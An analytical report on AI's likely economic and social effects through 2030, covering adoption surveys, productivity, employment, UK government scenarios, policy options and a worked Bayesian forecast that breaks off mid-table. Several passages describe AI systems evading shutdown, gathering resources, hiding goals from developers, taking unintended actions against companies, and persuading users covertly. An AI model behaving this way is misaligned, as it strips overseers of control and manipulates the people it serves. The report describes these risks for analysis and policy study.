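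The benefits are uneven too. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, found that 9 percent of workers saved eight or more hours a week and accounted for over half of all the time saved. Another 24 percent saved between one and eight hours. Even if everyone saved only the minimum for their group, the average saving across all workers would be about 2.8 percent of a 34.4-hour week, more than the Harvard tracker finds. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI.

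The tracker's figures also vary widely between surveys. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI and 6.3 percent of all work hours were spent using it. Both figures were lower in August, although the share of firms using AI rose over the summer. The tracker averages roughly 4,500 respondents per survey, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of nearly five points in the share of workers. Holidays or a change in who answered may have contributed, and a single survey cannot show whether use is growing or shrinking.

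### Productivity

Studies of programmers show large gains in the amount of code, but smaller gains in finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers told to double their output can also raise this count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

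Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. The weak-link formula also gives a 30 percent increase if coding is about 36 percent of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. That share is close to Narayanan's estimate that programmers spend a third of their time writing code.

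Scientists report a similar bottleneck. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. If scientists spend the saved time producing ideas that nobody has time to test, they may not make many more discoveries.

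Saving 2.1 percent of work hours would raise output per hour across the economy by about 2.1 percent if workers used all of that time to produce more. But the saving was already 1.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), which publishes the tracker's past results. The increase since then could have added only about 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth over the year. This estimate excludes gains from better work and new products, as well as some of what agents do without supervision.

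Official productivity figures are consistent with a gain of that size, but also with no gain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from its first estimate of 3.6 percent and the fastest since 2020. Over the full year, growth was 2.4 percent, almost the same as the average of 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. That average is well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, but it covers a period that began three years before ChatGPT came out.

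Some of the recent growth comes from building data centres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending on American data centres rises by $200 billion in a year and half of the increase pays for imported equipment. The other $100 billion adds about 0.3 percent to the output of a $30 trillion economy. Only increases in spending add to growth, so this contribution to growth would disappear if companies kept spending the same amount every year.

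Total factor productivity (TFP), which leaves out the contribution of extra equipment, grew an unremarkable 0.8 percent in 2025. The 2026 figure will not be available until 2027.

The third-quarter data also show that workers received little of the gain. Inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent over the year, while profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent. The Anthropic model predicts a shift from wages to profits, but profits rise and fall sharply for many other reasons.

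### Young workers and exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), as summarised by Karger and colleagues, found that after generative AI became widespread, employment fell 13 percent in relative terms among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment changed little for older workers, and wages in the exposed jobs rose. One explanation is that firms now use AI for the simple work they used to give to beginners.

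A relative fall in employment can be larger than the actual fall. If employment in the comparison group grew by 5 percent, for example, a relative fall of 13 percent would mean an actual fall of about 9 percent.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, their employment should have fallen most at the firms that used it. Weaker demand for what these occupations produce could explain the decline. AI could still be partly responsible, because a firm might stop hiring beginners in anticipation of better AI, or lose customers to a competitor that uses it.

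Two other studies that Karger and colleagues cite found little sign of a wider effect. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable.

All of these comparisons depend on knowing which jobs are exposed to AI. Bick and colleagues checked several common exposure scores against what workers actually do with AI. The scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical jobs, for instance, tend to score high, but clerical workers use AI relatively little, perhaps because of privacy rules. A study that puts many people in the wrong group will usually underestimate any real effect.

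Measures based on chatbot conversations have a different problem, because the software that sorts the conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation. It labels more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. The category includes both a lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper. Bick and colleagues' criticism also applies to the data Korinek and colleagues use to estimate that AI affects 14 percent of all tasks, so even the starting point of their scenarios is uncertain.

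The job losses among young workers could be real and still barely change the national employment figures. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up 2 percent of all workers (an invented figure). If 13 percent of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by 0.26 percent. Even if everyone who lost a job kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

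### What employers report

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their number of employees over the previous six months:

| Survey | Increased | Decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Tabarrok takes these results as good news for workers, since hardly any firms report a change and those that do are evenly divided. But the answers are not very reliable. In the first survey, 5.4 percent of firms reported an effect when only about 5 percent were using AI. The survey also counts firms rather than jobs, so large cuts at a few big companies would barely show up.

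In the second survey, Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more areas of the business, or investing more in fitting it into their operations, were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for this, they found no significant link between workers' own use of AI and job cuts. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the effects of shallow use in 2026 may not show what will happen when firms reorganise around AI.

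Executives also expect the effects to come later. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that nine in ten had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Both effects are small and close to the Anthropic model's modest scenario. Employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

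### Unemployment and hiring

U.S. unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which gives no sign of mass displacement, but hiring was weak. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Hourly pay rose 3.0 percent over the year, less than inflation.

The labour force shrank by a million people over the same year, according to Rainey, so the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. One economist Rainey quotes thinks hiring has slowed because "most people who want to work already have jobs". AI may even be adding jobs at the moment. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs in November, helped by heavy investment in AI, and construction gained 8,000.

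Monthly job figures are also too noisy to reveal a small effect. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that the bureau revised September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000. If AI removed 20,000 jobs a month, nobody could detect it from one month's total.

### What bond and share prices imply

If investors expected AI to make people much richer, interest rates should reflect it. People who expect higher incomes have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Economists often write this as

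r = ρ + γg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, growth that is one percentage point faster raises the interest rate by one point. If γ is 2, it raises the rate by two points.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance and thought it would add about one percentage point to growth. If investors agreed, interest rates would rise by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which would be hard to tell from ordinary bond market movements. Normal interest rates are therefore not evidence against the economists' forecast.

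Interest rates are better evidence against widespread belief in explosive growth, but even that belief would raise them less than one might expect. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that growth will be ten percentage points faster for the next ten years. If they were certain of it and γ were 2, the interest rate would rise by 20 points, according to the formula. A 20 percent chance raises the ten-year rate by only about 1.9 points, because investors value a safe bond mainly for what it pays if growth doesn't speed up, when they will be poorer and need the money more.

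AI could also move interest rates in either direction. Office workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Borrowing by companies to build data centres pushes rates up, whether or not the investment pays off. An investor who is sure the market is wrong may have to wait years for others to agree, and may not value the profit much in a far richer world.

Share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth can lower them across the market if the return investors require rises by more. In a simple model, a share is worth its next yearly dividend divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate of dividends. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 6 percent and growth of 2 percent, the share is worth $100. If AI raises both growth and the required return by one percentage point, the share is still worth $100. If growth rises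 by one point and the required return by two, the price falls to $80.

AI companies' share prices also depend on which companies make the profits. Nvidia's share price fell sharply between May and November, while AI was improving rapidly. Investors may have worried about competition or too much spending on data centres, but neither would prevent AI from transforming the economy. Cheap AI from many competing suppliers might spread faster while earning each supplier less.

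### Small effects or late effects

Korinek and colleagues say the muted totals could mean either that AI's effects will stay modest or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. It isn't possible to tell which from today's totals, because all three of the model's scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026.

The model's formula for the years in between shows when the scenarios would diverge. It assumes that the share of tasks AI can affect and the share of those tasks people use it for both follow S-shaped curves. The table combines the two shares into the share of all tasks done with AI and a rough estimate of the effect on TFP.

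| Measure | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Tasks done with AI, mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Tasks done with AI, mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| Tasks done with AI, start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Points added to TFP growth, year to mid-2027 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Points added to TFP growth, year to mid-2028 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

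The amount of work done with AI has to grow by about 37 percent in the first year of the modest scenario, double in the substantial one and more than triple in the extreme one. The growth measured in surveys is closest to the modest pace. The share of firms using AI rose 42 percent in the 11 months to October 2026, and the share of work hours saved rose by a third between early 2025 and early 2026.

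But the revenue of the leading AI companies has more than tripled each year since 2022, which would fit the extreme scenario. That revenue comes from all over the world and from a small number of very heavy users, especially programmers, so it probably overstates how fast AI is spreading through ordinary American jobs. Surveys of workers may understate the spread, because an agent that works overnight adds little to the hours a person spends using AI. The evidence so far therefore favours the modest scenario for 2027, but not strongly enough to rule out the others by 2030.

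Data on AI use should be the first to show which scenario is happening. If hours spent with AI grow in step with the tasks done with it, the Harvard tracker's 5.3 percent would reach about 7 percent by August 2027 in the modest scenario, 11 percent in the substantial one and 17 percent in the extreme one. Because the results have moved so much, several surveys in a row would be much better evidence than one. Firms' plans can give some earlier warning. In late 2025, more than 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to a government study reported by TechInformed. But such plans show only how many firms expect to use AI, not how much work they will use it for.

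The effect on productivity will take longer to see. The next quarterly figures are due on 4 February 2027, but one quarter of data isn't enough to distinguish an extra 0.1 points of yearly growth from an extra 0.3. The extreme scenario should be visible in the annual TFP figures for 2027, due in 2028. The modest and substantial scenarios may be hard to tell apart until the 2028 figures come out in 2029.

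The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish new job figures every month, starting on 8 January 2027. The most useful sign in them that AI is displacing workers would be unemployment rising among office workers but staying low among others, since a recession would usually hurt both groups. It would be stronger evidence if firms that use AI widely were cutting more jobs than similar firms that don't, and this could appear well before the national unemployment rate moved.

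## What each scenario would mean for society

Growth and employment figures leave out much of what people would notice about AI in 2030, such as whether they can trust a video of a politician or whether their children can find a first job. The Government Office for Science describes these effects in its five scenarios. Some of the effects require only the AI of 2026, so they could appear in any scenario. Others require AI that matches people at most cognitive work, or AI that improves itself.

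| Area | Possible in any scenario | Needs human-level AI | Needs self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a career | Fewer junior jobs in the most exposed offices | Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors | Most people can add little through cognitive work |
| Relationships | AI companions, and less need to ask other people for help | AI agents keep up working relationships with colleagues | AI is more engaging to talk to than many people |
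| Politics | Persuasive chatbots and fake media | Mass job losses make AI the decisive political issue | States fear permanent defeat if they fall slightly behind |
| Public services | Doctors use AI to help with diagnosis | Personal care plans, and expert advice for everyone | Decades of medical research in a few years |
| Human control | Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for | People approve decisions and rarely change them | AI hides its goals while it runs critical systems |

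The last two columns show what better AI would make possible. Laws, firms and voters would still affect what happened, so two countries with equally capable AI could turn out very differently.

### If AI stops improving

None of the British scenarios covers a plateau, but the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes one with two endings. In the first, investors lose interest after a disappointing training run in 2027, cheap models run on ordinary phones, and people have time to adapt. In the second, outsiders remove the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download, and ransomware attacks overwhelm shops and local governments. Because the second ending starts with a breakthrough that makes agents much more reliable, it is more useful as a warning about releasing powerful models than as an example of a plateau.

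AI can already persuade people better than elite debaters can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' views on British policies. The debaters included four world champions, who could win up to £1,000 and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes, about 37 per conversation, and disappeared when AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months.

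The people in those experiments had agreed to a long conversation about politics, which few chatbot users ask for. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that secretly tried to persuade its users. For eight weeks, it argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved a hypothetical vote by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive scale showed a small effect. A single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved the vote by 21 points.

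Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, the subject didn't come up for 40 percent of users, so they never encountered the hidden argument. But this explains only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it averaged 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, among them. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, about six times as large.

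Anyone who wants to sway an election with AI therefore has to engage voters in a real argument first. In Slow Burn, hostile states send agents to talk to voters online. Even if these agents change few votes, they might still do harm, because people who suspect that any stranger online could be a machine have less reason to trust each other. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that equal access to AI wouldn't prevent power from becoming concentrated. If every campaign used the same few models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for.

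AI is also becoming part of young people's social lives. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33 percent had used AI as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but this may be because lonely people are more likely to look for a friend. About 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so these results are still some distance from the Slow Burn scenario, in which many young people depend on AI for friendship, therapy and romance.

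The evidence of cause and effect is better for everyday use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used AI mainly to get things done. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and spent more time with people, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to AI. Some had asked another person for help with things they would normally have given to AI. Participants knew they were in an experiment, which may have affected their answers. Still, the result suggests that AI can make people lonelier simply by being useful. If so, the effect will spread as more people use AI, even if the technology stops improving.

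The effect on education is less clear. Drawing on a survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers in late 2025, the Digital Wellness Lab concluded in *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* that AI can both support learning and interfere with it. The effect probably depends largely on whether a student asks for an explanation or a finished essay.

### If AI improves but the economy changes slowly

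Slow Burn is the closest British match for the gradual-change scenario. Open Frontier has equally capable AI, much of it free to download. The table gives the office's scores for all five British scenarios:

| Scenario | Capability | Access to models | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
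| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A 5 means a lot of the thing in question, so it is welcome for security and unwelcome for job displacement.

In Slow Burn, many office workers spend their day managing several AI agents and checking on them occasionally. Finance, technology and professional services use AI most. Public opposition discourages some uses in hospitals, schools and courts, so public services probably change less than offices do. The scenario also includes populist campaigns against AI, which are easy to imagine because proposals for new data centres have already become a political issue in parts of the United States.

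In Open Frontier, small firms and criminals alike can adapt free models to their own needs at very little cost. AI runs hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down. Open models also spread power between countries. Britain depends less on American companies because European and Chinese ones can compete with them, but most countries outside the US and Europe come to rely on Chinese systems. Neither scenario gives a government both wide access and good security.

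Nolan reports that the average price businesses paid for a million AI tokens fell by 41 percent between March and September 2026, as many switched to cheaper models. Some of those models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the drop isn't evidence that power is spreading beyond the leading companies.

Loss of control doesn't require human-level AI either. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unintended actions against real companies, according to Nolan. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of one such case, a July breach involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. These incidents are much less serious than the ones in Open Frontier, but they make it harder to treat rogue agents as a distant problem.

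Both scenarios are hard on people starting their careers, because junior jobs disappear first. A law firm that stops hiring trainees saves money immediately, but ten years later it may have nobody who is ready to become a partner or who has learned to spot a bad clause by reading many contracts. In Anthropic's survey of the public, many people worried about entry-level jobs and the prospects of younger generations.

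Slow progress might also make governments complacent. The Government Office for Science warns that a breakthrough in the 2030s could surprise institutions that had got used to a slower pace, although it notes that they would have had longer to prepare.

### If AI reaches human level

In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the two British scenarios with human-level AI, health care improves through better diagnosis and personalised care plans, and anyone can get expert help with a legal document or a financial model. Institutions may struggle to cope with the extra demand. If a tenant can write a strong appeal in a minute, for example, a housing tribunal may receive ten times as many appeals but have the same number of judges.

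The two scenarios differ most in what happens to workers. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks because of the law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting many jobs, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. The unemployed spend less, which cancels out almost all the growth Britain would otherwise have gained from AI.

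The scenarios also differ in who owns the technology. In Transformation Economy, two American companies have nearly the whole market, and much of the profit from AI in Britain goes abroad. In Augmented Growth, several American companies compete, and allied countries agree on safety standards. The office thinks the economy in that scenario could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. That would be fast for modern Britain but ordinary for the US since the Second World War.

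The office changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters most. A law that keeps people involved might have less effect than Augmented Growth suggests if computing power were plentiful and an AI worker cost a tenth as much as a human. The office expects the barriers to weaken after 2030.

Even the better outcome has drawbacks. In Augmented Growth, many workers let their skills decline and can't do their jobs when the AI fails. In Transformation Economy, people still approve major decisions but overrule AI less and less. Both problems can arise even if the AI follows instructions. A manager who has accepted a thousand good recommendations in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely, and after a few years may no longer be able to judge it.

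Losing work would also affect people in ways that money doesn't fix. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, compares groups of people who live without ordinary jobs. Losing a job involuntarily harms mental and physical health more than the lost income can explain, and the harm grows the longer someone is out of work. Retired people are generally content if they chose to retire. Unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same, presumably because nobody expects them to have a job any more.

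This suggests that the distribution of job losses matters. If AI put a tenth of office workers out of work while their neighbours kept their jobs, those workers would probably suffer more than they would in a society where everyone worked less. In an American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67 percent thought people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Most lottery winners keep working, even after a large win. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected only a slight effect on overall happiness, forecasting average life satisfaction in the US in 2030 of 6.5 out of 10 if AI progress is rapid and 6.7 if it is slow. But the average could differ this little even if many of the people who lost their jobs were miserable.

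### What policy could change

The Transformation Economy scenario describes what might happen if British ministers did nothing. Some American states have already begun to act. Brookings, a research institute, points to proposals such as a "right to retraining" and rules that keep a person involved in automated work. Such measures could help move a country from a scenario like Transformation Economy towards Augmented Growth.

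Economists strongly prefer retraining to the bolder options. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8 percent of them supported retraining help for workers who leave jobs at high risk of automation. If AI progress is rapid, they expected retraining to raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people, and annual growth by 0.2 points. They expected participation to be 2.2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, so retraining would offset a little under half of that difference.

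They were much less keen on a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The version in the survey would pay every American adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15 percent tax on goods and services. Economists expected it to lower labor force participation by two points, or about 5.5 million people. Among economists, 37.4 percent supported it and 38.2 percent opposed it, while 47.9 percent of the public supported it. The gap was far wider for a guaranteed government job, which 57.1 percent of the public wanted but only 13.7 percent of economists did.

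Trials of basic income have had more favourable results. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), they have generally found little effect on how much people work and some improvement in wellbeing. The economists could still be right, because people in a trial don't pay the tax a national scheme would need, and few would leave a career for a payment that stops in two years. No country has yet made a basic income permanent.

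A fall in participation isn't always bad, either. If two million of those 5.5 million people left jobs they disliked to look after their children or study, Chan and colleagues' evidence suggests that many would be no worse off, because they chose to leave. But the review concludes that cash alone is "highly insufficient", because work also gives people company, structure and a sense of being useful. It suggests volunteering, civic roles and state jobs as partial substitutes. The Gulf states have tried state jobs on a large scale. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, which kept wellbeing high but left people dependent on the state.

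The choice between these policies depends partly on the forecast. According to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), people who see AI as a normal technology tend to favour retraining, while those who expect it to displace workers on a huge scale favour basic income. Retraining works only if there are jobs to retrain for. In the Transformation Economy scenario, where half of the displaced workers never find another job, retraining would help some people compete for the remaining jobs but do little to reduce the number out of work.

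Either policy could be harder to pay for in some countries than in others. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks very fast growth would give the US government an "unimaginable" amount of money to help displaced workers, but a country where wages fall and the profits go abroad would have less to tax. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers changes to the taxation and ownership of capital, partly for this reason. A British government, though, could tax only the AI profits within its jurisdiction.

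The public's views on these questions may not be very firm. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, one conversation moved the hypothetical vote on basic income by 21 points, enough to turn 47.9 percent support into a large majority or a small minority. The researchers chose the subject partly because few Americans have settled opinions about it and because AI companies have an interest in how governments respond to job losses.

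### If AI research speeds itself up

In Take-Off, self-improving AI overtakes human experts in 2029. Decades of scientific discoveries arrive within years, clinical trials run faster than ever, and the economy grows as it did in the post-war boom. Patients would see little benefit by 2030. If a trial programme that normally takes 12 years ran four times as fast, a drug that AI designed in 2029 would reach them in 2032. The main benefits would therefore come in the decade after 2030, and only if the world got through the first few years safely.

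One danger is that a few owners control AI that does exactly what they want. In Take-Off, the leading American companies and the US government control the best systems together. Close allies get limited access several months later, and the public after that. In the meantime, whoever runs millions of expert AI workers has a huge advantage in business, research and war. A small, early example of restricted access came in September 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute did not get to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to Nolan, some British officials suspected pressure from Washington, but nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access.

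The other danger is that nobody controls the AI. In Take-Off, training gives the leading system a goal of resisting human control, and its developers don't notice. They give it power over critical systems because they fear losing a race with China. When something goes wrong, the incident looks isolated and the repair seems to work. People keep approving recommendations they no longer understand. The office thinks the system could, in the most extreme case, threaten humanity's existence.

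Some people who build AI take this possibility very seriously. Hawley's letter to OpenAI cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Three people from one company are not a survey, and the figure covers a period that runs well past 2030. If the risk were 10 percent and the same every year, the chance over the next three years would be

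1 − 0.9^0.3 = 0.031

or about 3 percent. The true figure on these researchers' view is probably lower for the years before 2030, since most accounts of such a catastrophe need AI more powerful than today's. Even a fraction of 3 percent would be a very large risk by the standards that governments apply to nuclear power or aviation.

Others think the whole picture is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control. The economist Ben Moll, who has bet against explosive growth, thinks AI insiders wrongly assume that the whole economy works like their own sector, as German industry insiders did in the gas crisis of 2022.

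Moll's argument is stronger against explosive growth than against loss of control. An AI system that ran the electricity grid could do terrible damage even in an economy growing at only 2 percent a year. Slow adoption would still help, because a cautious grid operator wouldn't hand over control, and engineers would have more time to find hidden goals in the system. The disagreement is largely about whether competition would push companies and armies to trust AI before they had good reason to.

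The British scenarios can't settle that, because none of them combines the most capable AI with good security. Take-Off scores 5 for capability and 1 for security, and the office says that better futures are possible with the right intervention. One possible way to get there appears in Augmented Growth, where security is excellent because dangerous incidents frightened governments and companies into fixing the problems and agreeing on standards. This can only work if people find out about the incidents. Nolan notes that the Trump administration's AI framework has no process for companies to report serious incidents publicly, while the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report them to national authorities.

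## Building a probability distribution and updating it: a worked example

Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are, and Korinek and colleagues calculated how modest, substantial and extreme economic change would affect GDP. The example below combines their results to give each economic outcome a probability. The other inputs are invented, so the example illustrates a method and is not a forecast.

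### Steps 1 to 3: from AI progress to economic change

Step 1 is to assign a probability to each level of AI progress. The example uses the economists' averages, rounded to 39 percent for slow progress, 47 percent for moderate and 14 percent for rapid.

Step 2 is to estimate how the economy would respond. In this example, if progress is slow, there is an 85 percent chance of modest economic change, a 14 percent chance of substantial change and a 1 percent chance of extreme change. If progress is moderate, the chances are 55, 40 and 5 percent, and if it is rapid, they are 25, 45 and 30 percent. Modest change remains possible even with rapid progress because the AI may arrive late or firms may be slow to use it.

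Step 3 multiplies the probabilities along each row and adds up the columns.

| AI progress | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% × 85% = 33.15% | 39% × 14% = 5.46% | 39% × 1% = 0.39% |
| Moderate | 47% × 55% = 25.85% | 47% × 40% = 18.80% | 47% × 5% = 2.35% |
| Rapid | 14% × 25% = 3.50% | 14% × 45% = 6.30% | 14% × 30% = 4.20% |
| Total | 62.5% | 30.6% | 6.9% |

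A third of the probability of extreme change comes from moderate progress, which is much less likely than rapid progress to cause it but much more likely to happen.

The boldest assumption is the 30 percent chance of extreme change if progress is rapid. The extreme scenario has growth averaging 7.9 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, but when Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, they found only a 10 percent chance of growth above 6.4 percent. Even for 2050, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* saw a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by 10 percent or more if AI progress was rapid. Someone who trusted these forecasters could lower the 30 percent to 10 and move the other 20 points to substantial change. The overall probability of extreme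 change would then fall from 6.9 to 4.1 percent.

### Step 4: the average and the tail

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, GDP at the start of 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent above the no-AI path. Weighting these gaps by their probabilities gives the average:

0.625 × 1.6 + 0.306 × 8.3 + 0.069 × 32.4 = 5.8

Extreme change has a 7 percent chance but accounts for 2.2 of the average's 5.8 percentage points, or nearly two fifths. The average therefore describes none of the three outcomes well. A finance ministry that counted on tax revenue from an economy 5.8 percent larger would have a more than 60 percent chance of collecting less than it expected. But a ministry planning support for people who lose their jobs can't look only at the most likely outcome, because unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario.

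It is tempting to skip step 2 and treat slow, moderate and rapid progress as if they were the same as modest, substantial and extreme change. The average gap would then be

0.39 × 1.6 + 0.47 × 8.3 + 0.14 × 32.4 = 9.1

This is more than 50% larger, mainly because the shortcut leaves out every case in which AI becomes very capable but firms are slow to use it.

### Step 5: updating on new evidence

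Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should move a probability:

P(scenario | evidence) = P(scenario) × P(evidence | scenario) / P(evidence)

Suppose the evidence is strong productivity growth by 2028, and a forecaster thinks this has a 5 percent chance under modest change, 50 percent under substantial change and 90 percent under extreme change.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
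| Probability before | 62.5% | 30.6% | 6.9% |
| Chance of strong productivity growth | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| The two multiplied | 3.1% | 15.3% | 6.2% |
| Probability after strong growth | 13% | 62% | 25% |
| Probability after no strong growth | 79% | 20% | 1% |

The products in the third row add up to just under 25 percent, which is the overall chance of strong growth. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities. Strong growth is most likely under extreme change, but substantial change is still the more likely explanation because it started out more than four times as likely.

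Strong productivity growth would also raise the probability of rapid AI progress from 14 to 29 percent, if productivity depends on AI progress only through these three economic outcomes.

The average GDP gap rises to 13.6 percent if strong growth appears and falls to 3.2 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by the chances of the two results, these average 5.8 percent, the same as the original estimate. This always happens with Bayes' rule, so forecasters who expect future evidence to push their estimate up should raise it now. Alexander points out that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Anyone who expects to be surprised in the same direction in 2027 has a reason to change the numbers in step 1.

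The update depends heavily on the 5 percent chance of seeing strong productivity growth under modest change. Productivity growth can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. If that chance were 15 percent, seeing strong growth would leave the probability of modest change at 30 percent instead of 13, and the probability of extreme change would reach only 20 percent. The forecaster should therefore decide what counts as "strong" before the data arrive, such as total factor productivity (TFP) growth that averages at least 2 percent over 2027 and 2028. The forecaster could then use past data to check how often growth has been that fast without AI.

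### Which inputs matter most

Someone who expects faster AI progress might assign a probability of 15 percent to slow progress, 45 percent to moderate and 40 percent to rapid. Repeating steps 1 to 3 then gives 47.5 percent for modest change, 38.1 percent for substantial and 14.4 percent for extreme. The average GDP gap rises from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. A more cautious revision would lower the probability of slow progress to 24 percent because of what AI achieved in 2026, and raise the other two in proportion. That gives an average gap of 6.5 percent.

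Changing step 2 can have a larger effect. The next table adds two invented sets of assumptions, a slow response and a fast response. Someone who agrees with Narayanan that firms need decades to reorganise might choose the slow response, and someone who thinks AI agents will do much of the reorganising might choose the fast one. Each cell gives the chances of modest, substantial and extreme change.

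| AI progress | Slow response | Original example | Fast response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 95 / 5 / 0 | 85 / 14 / 1 | 70 / 27 / 3 |
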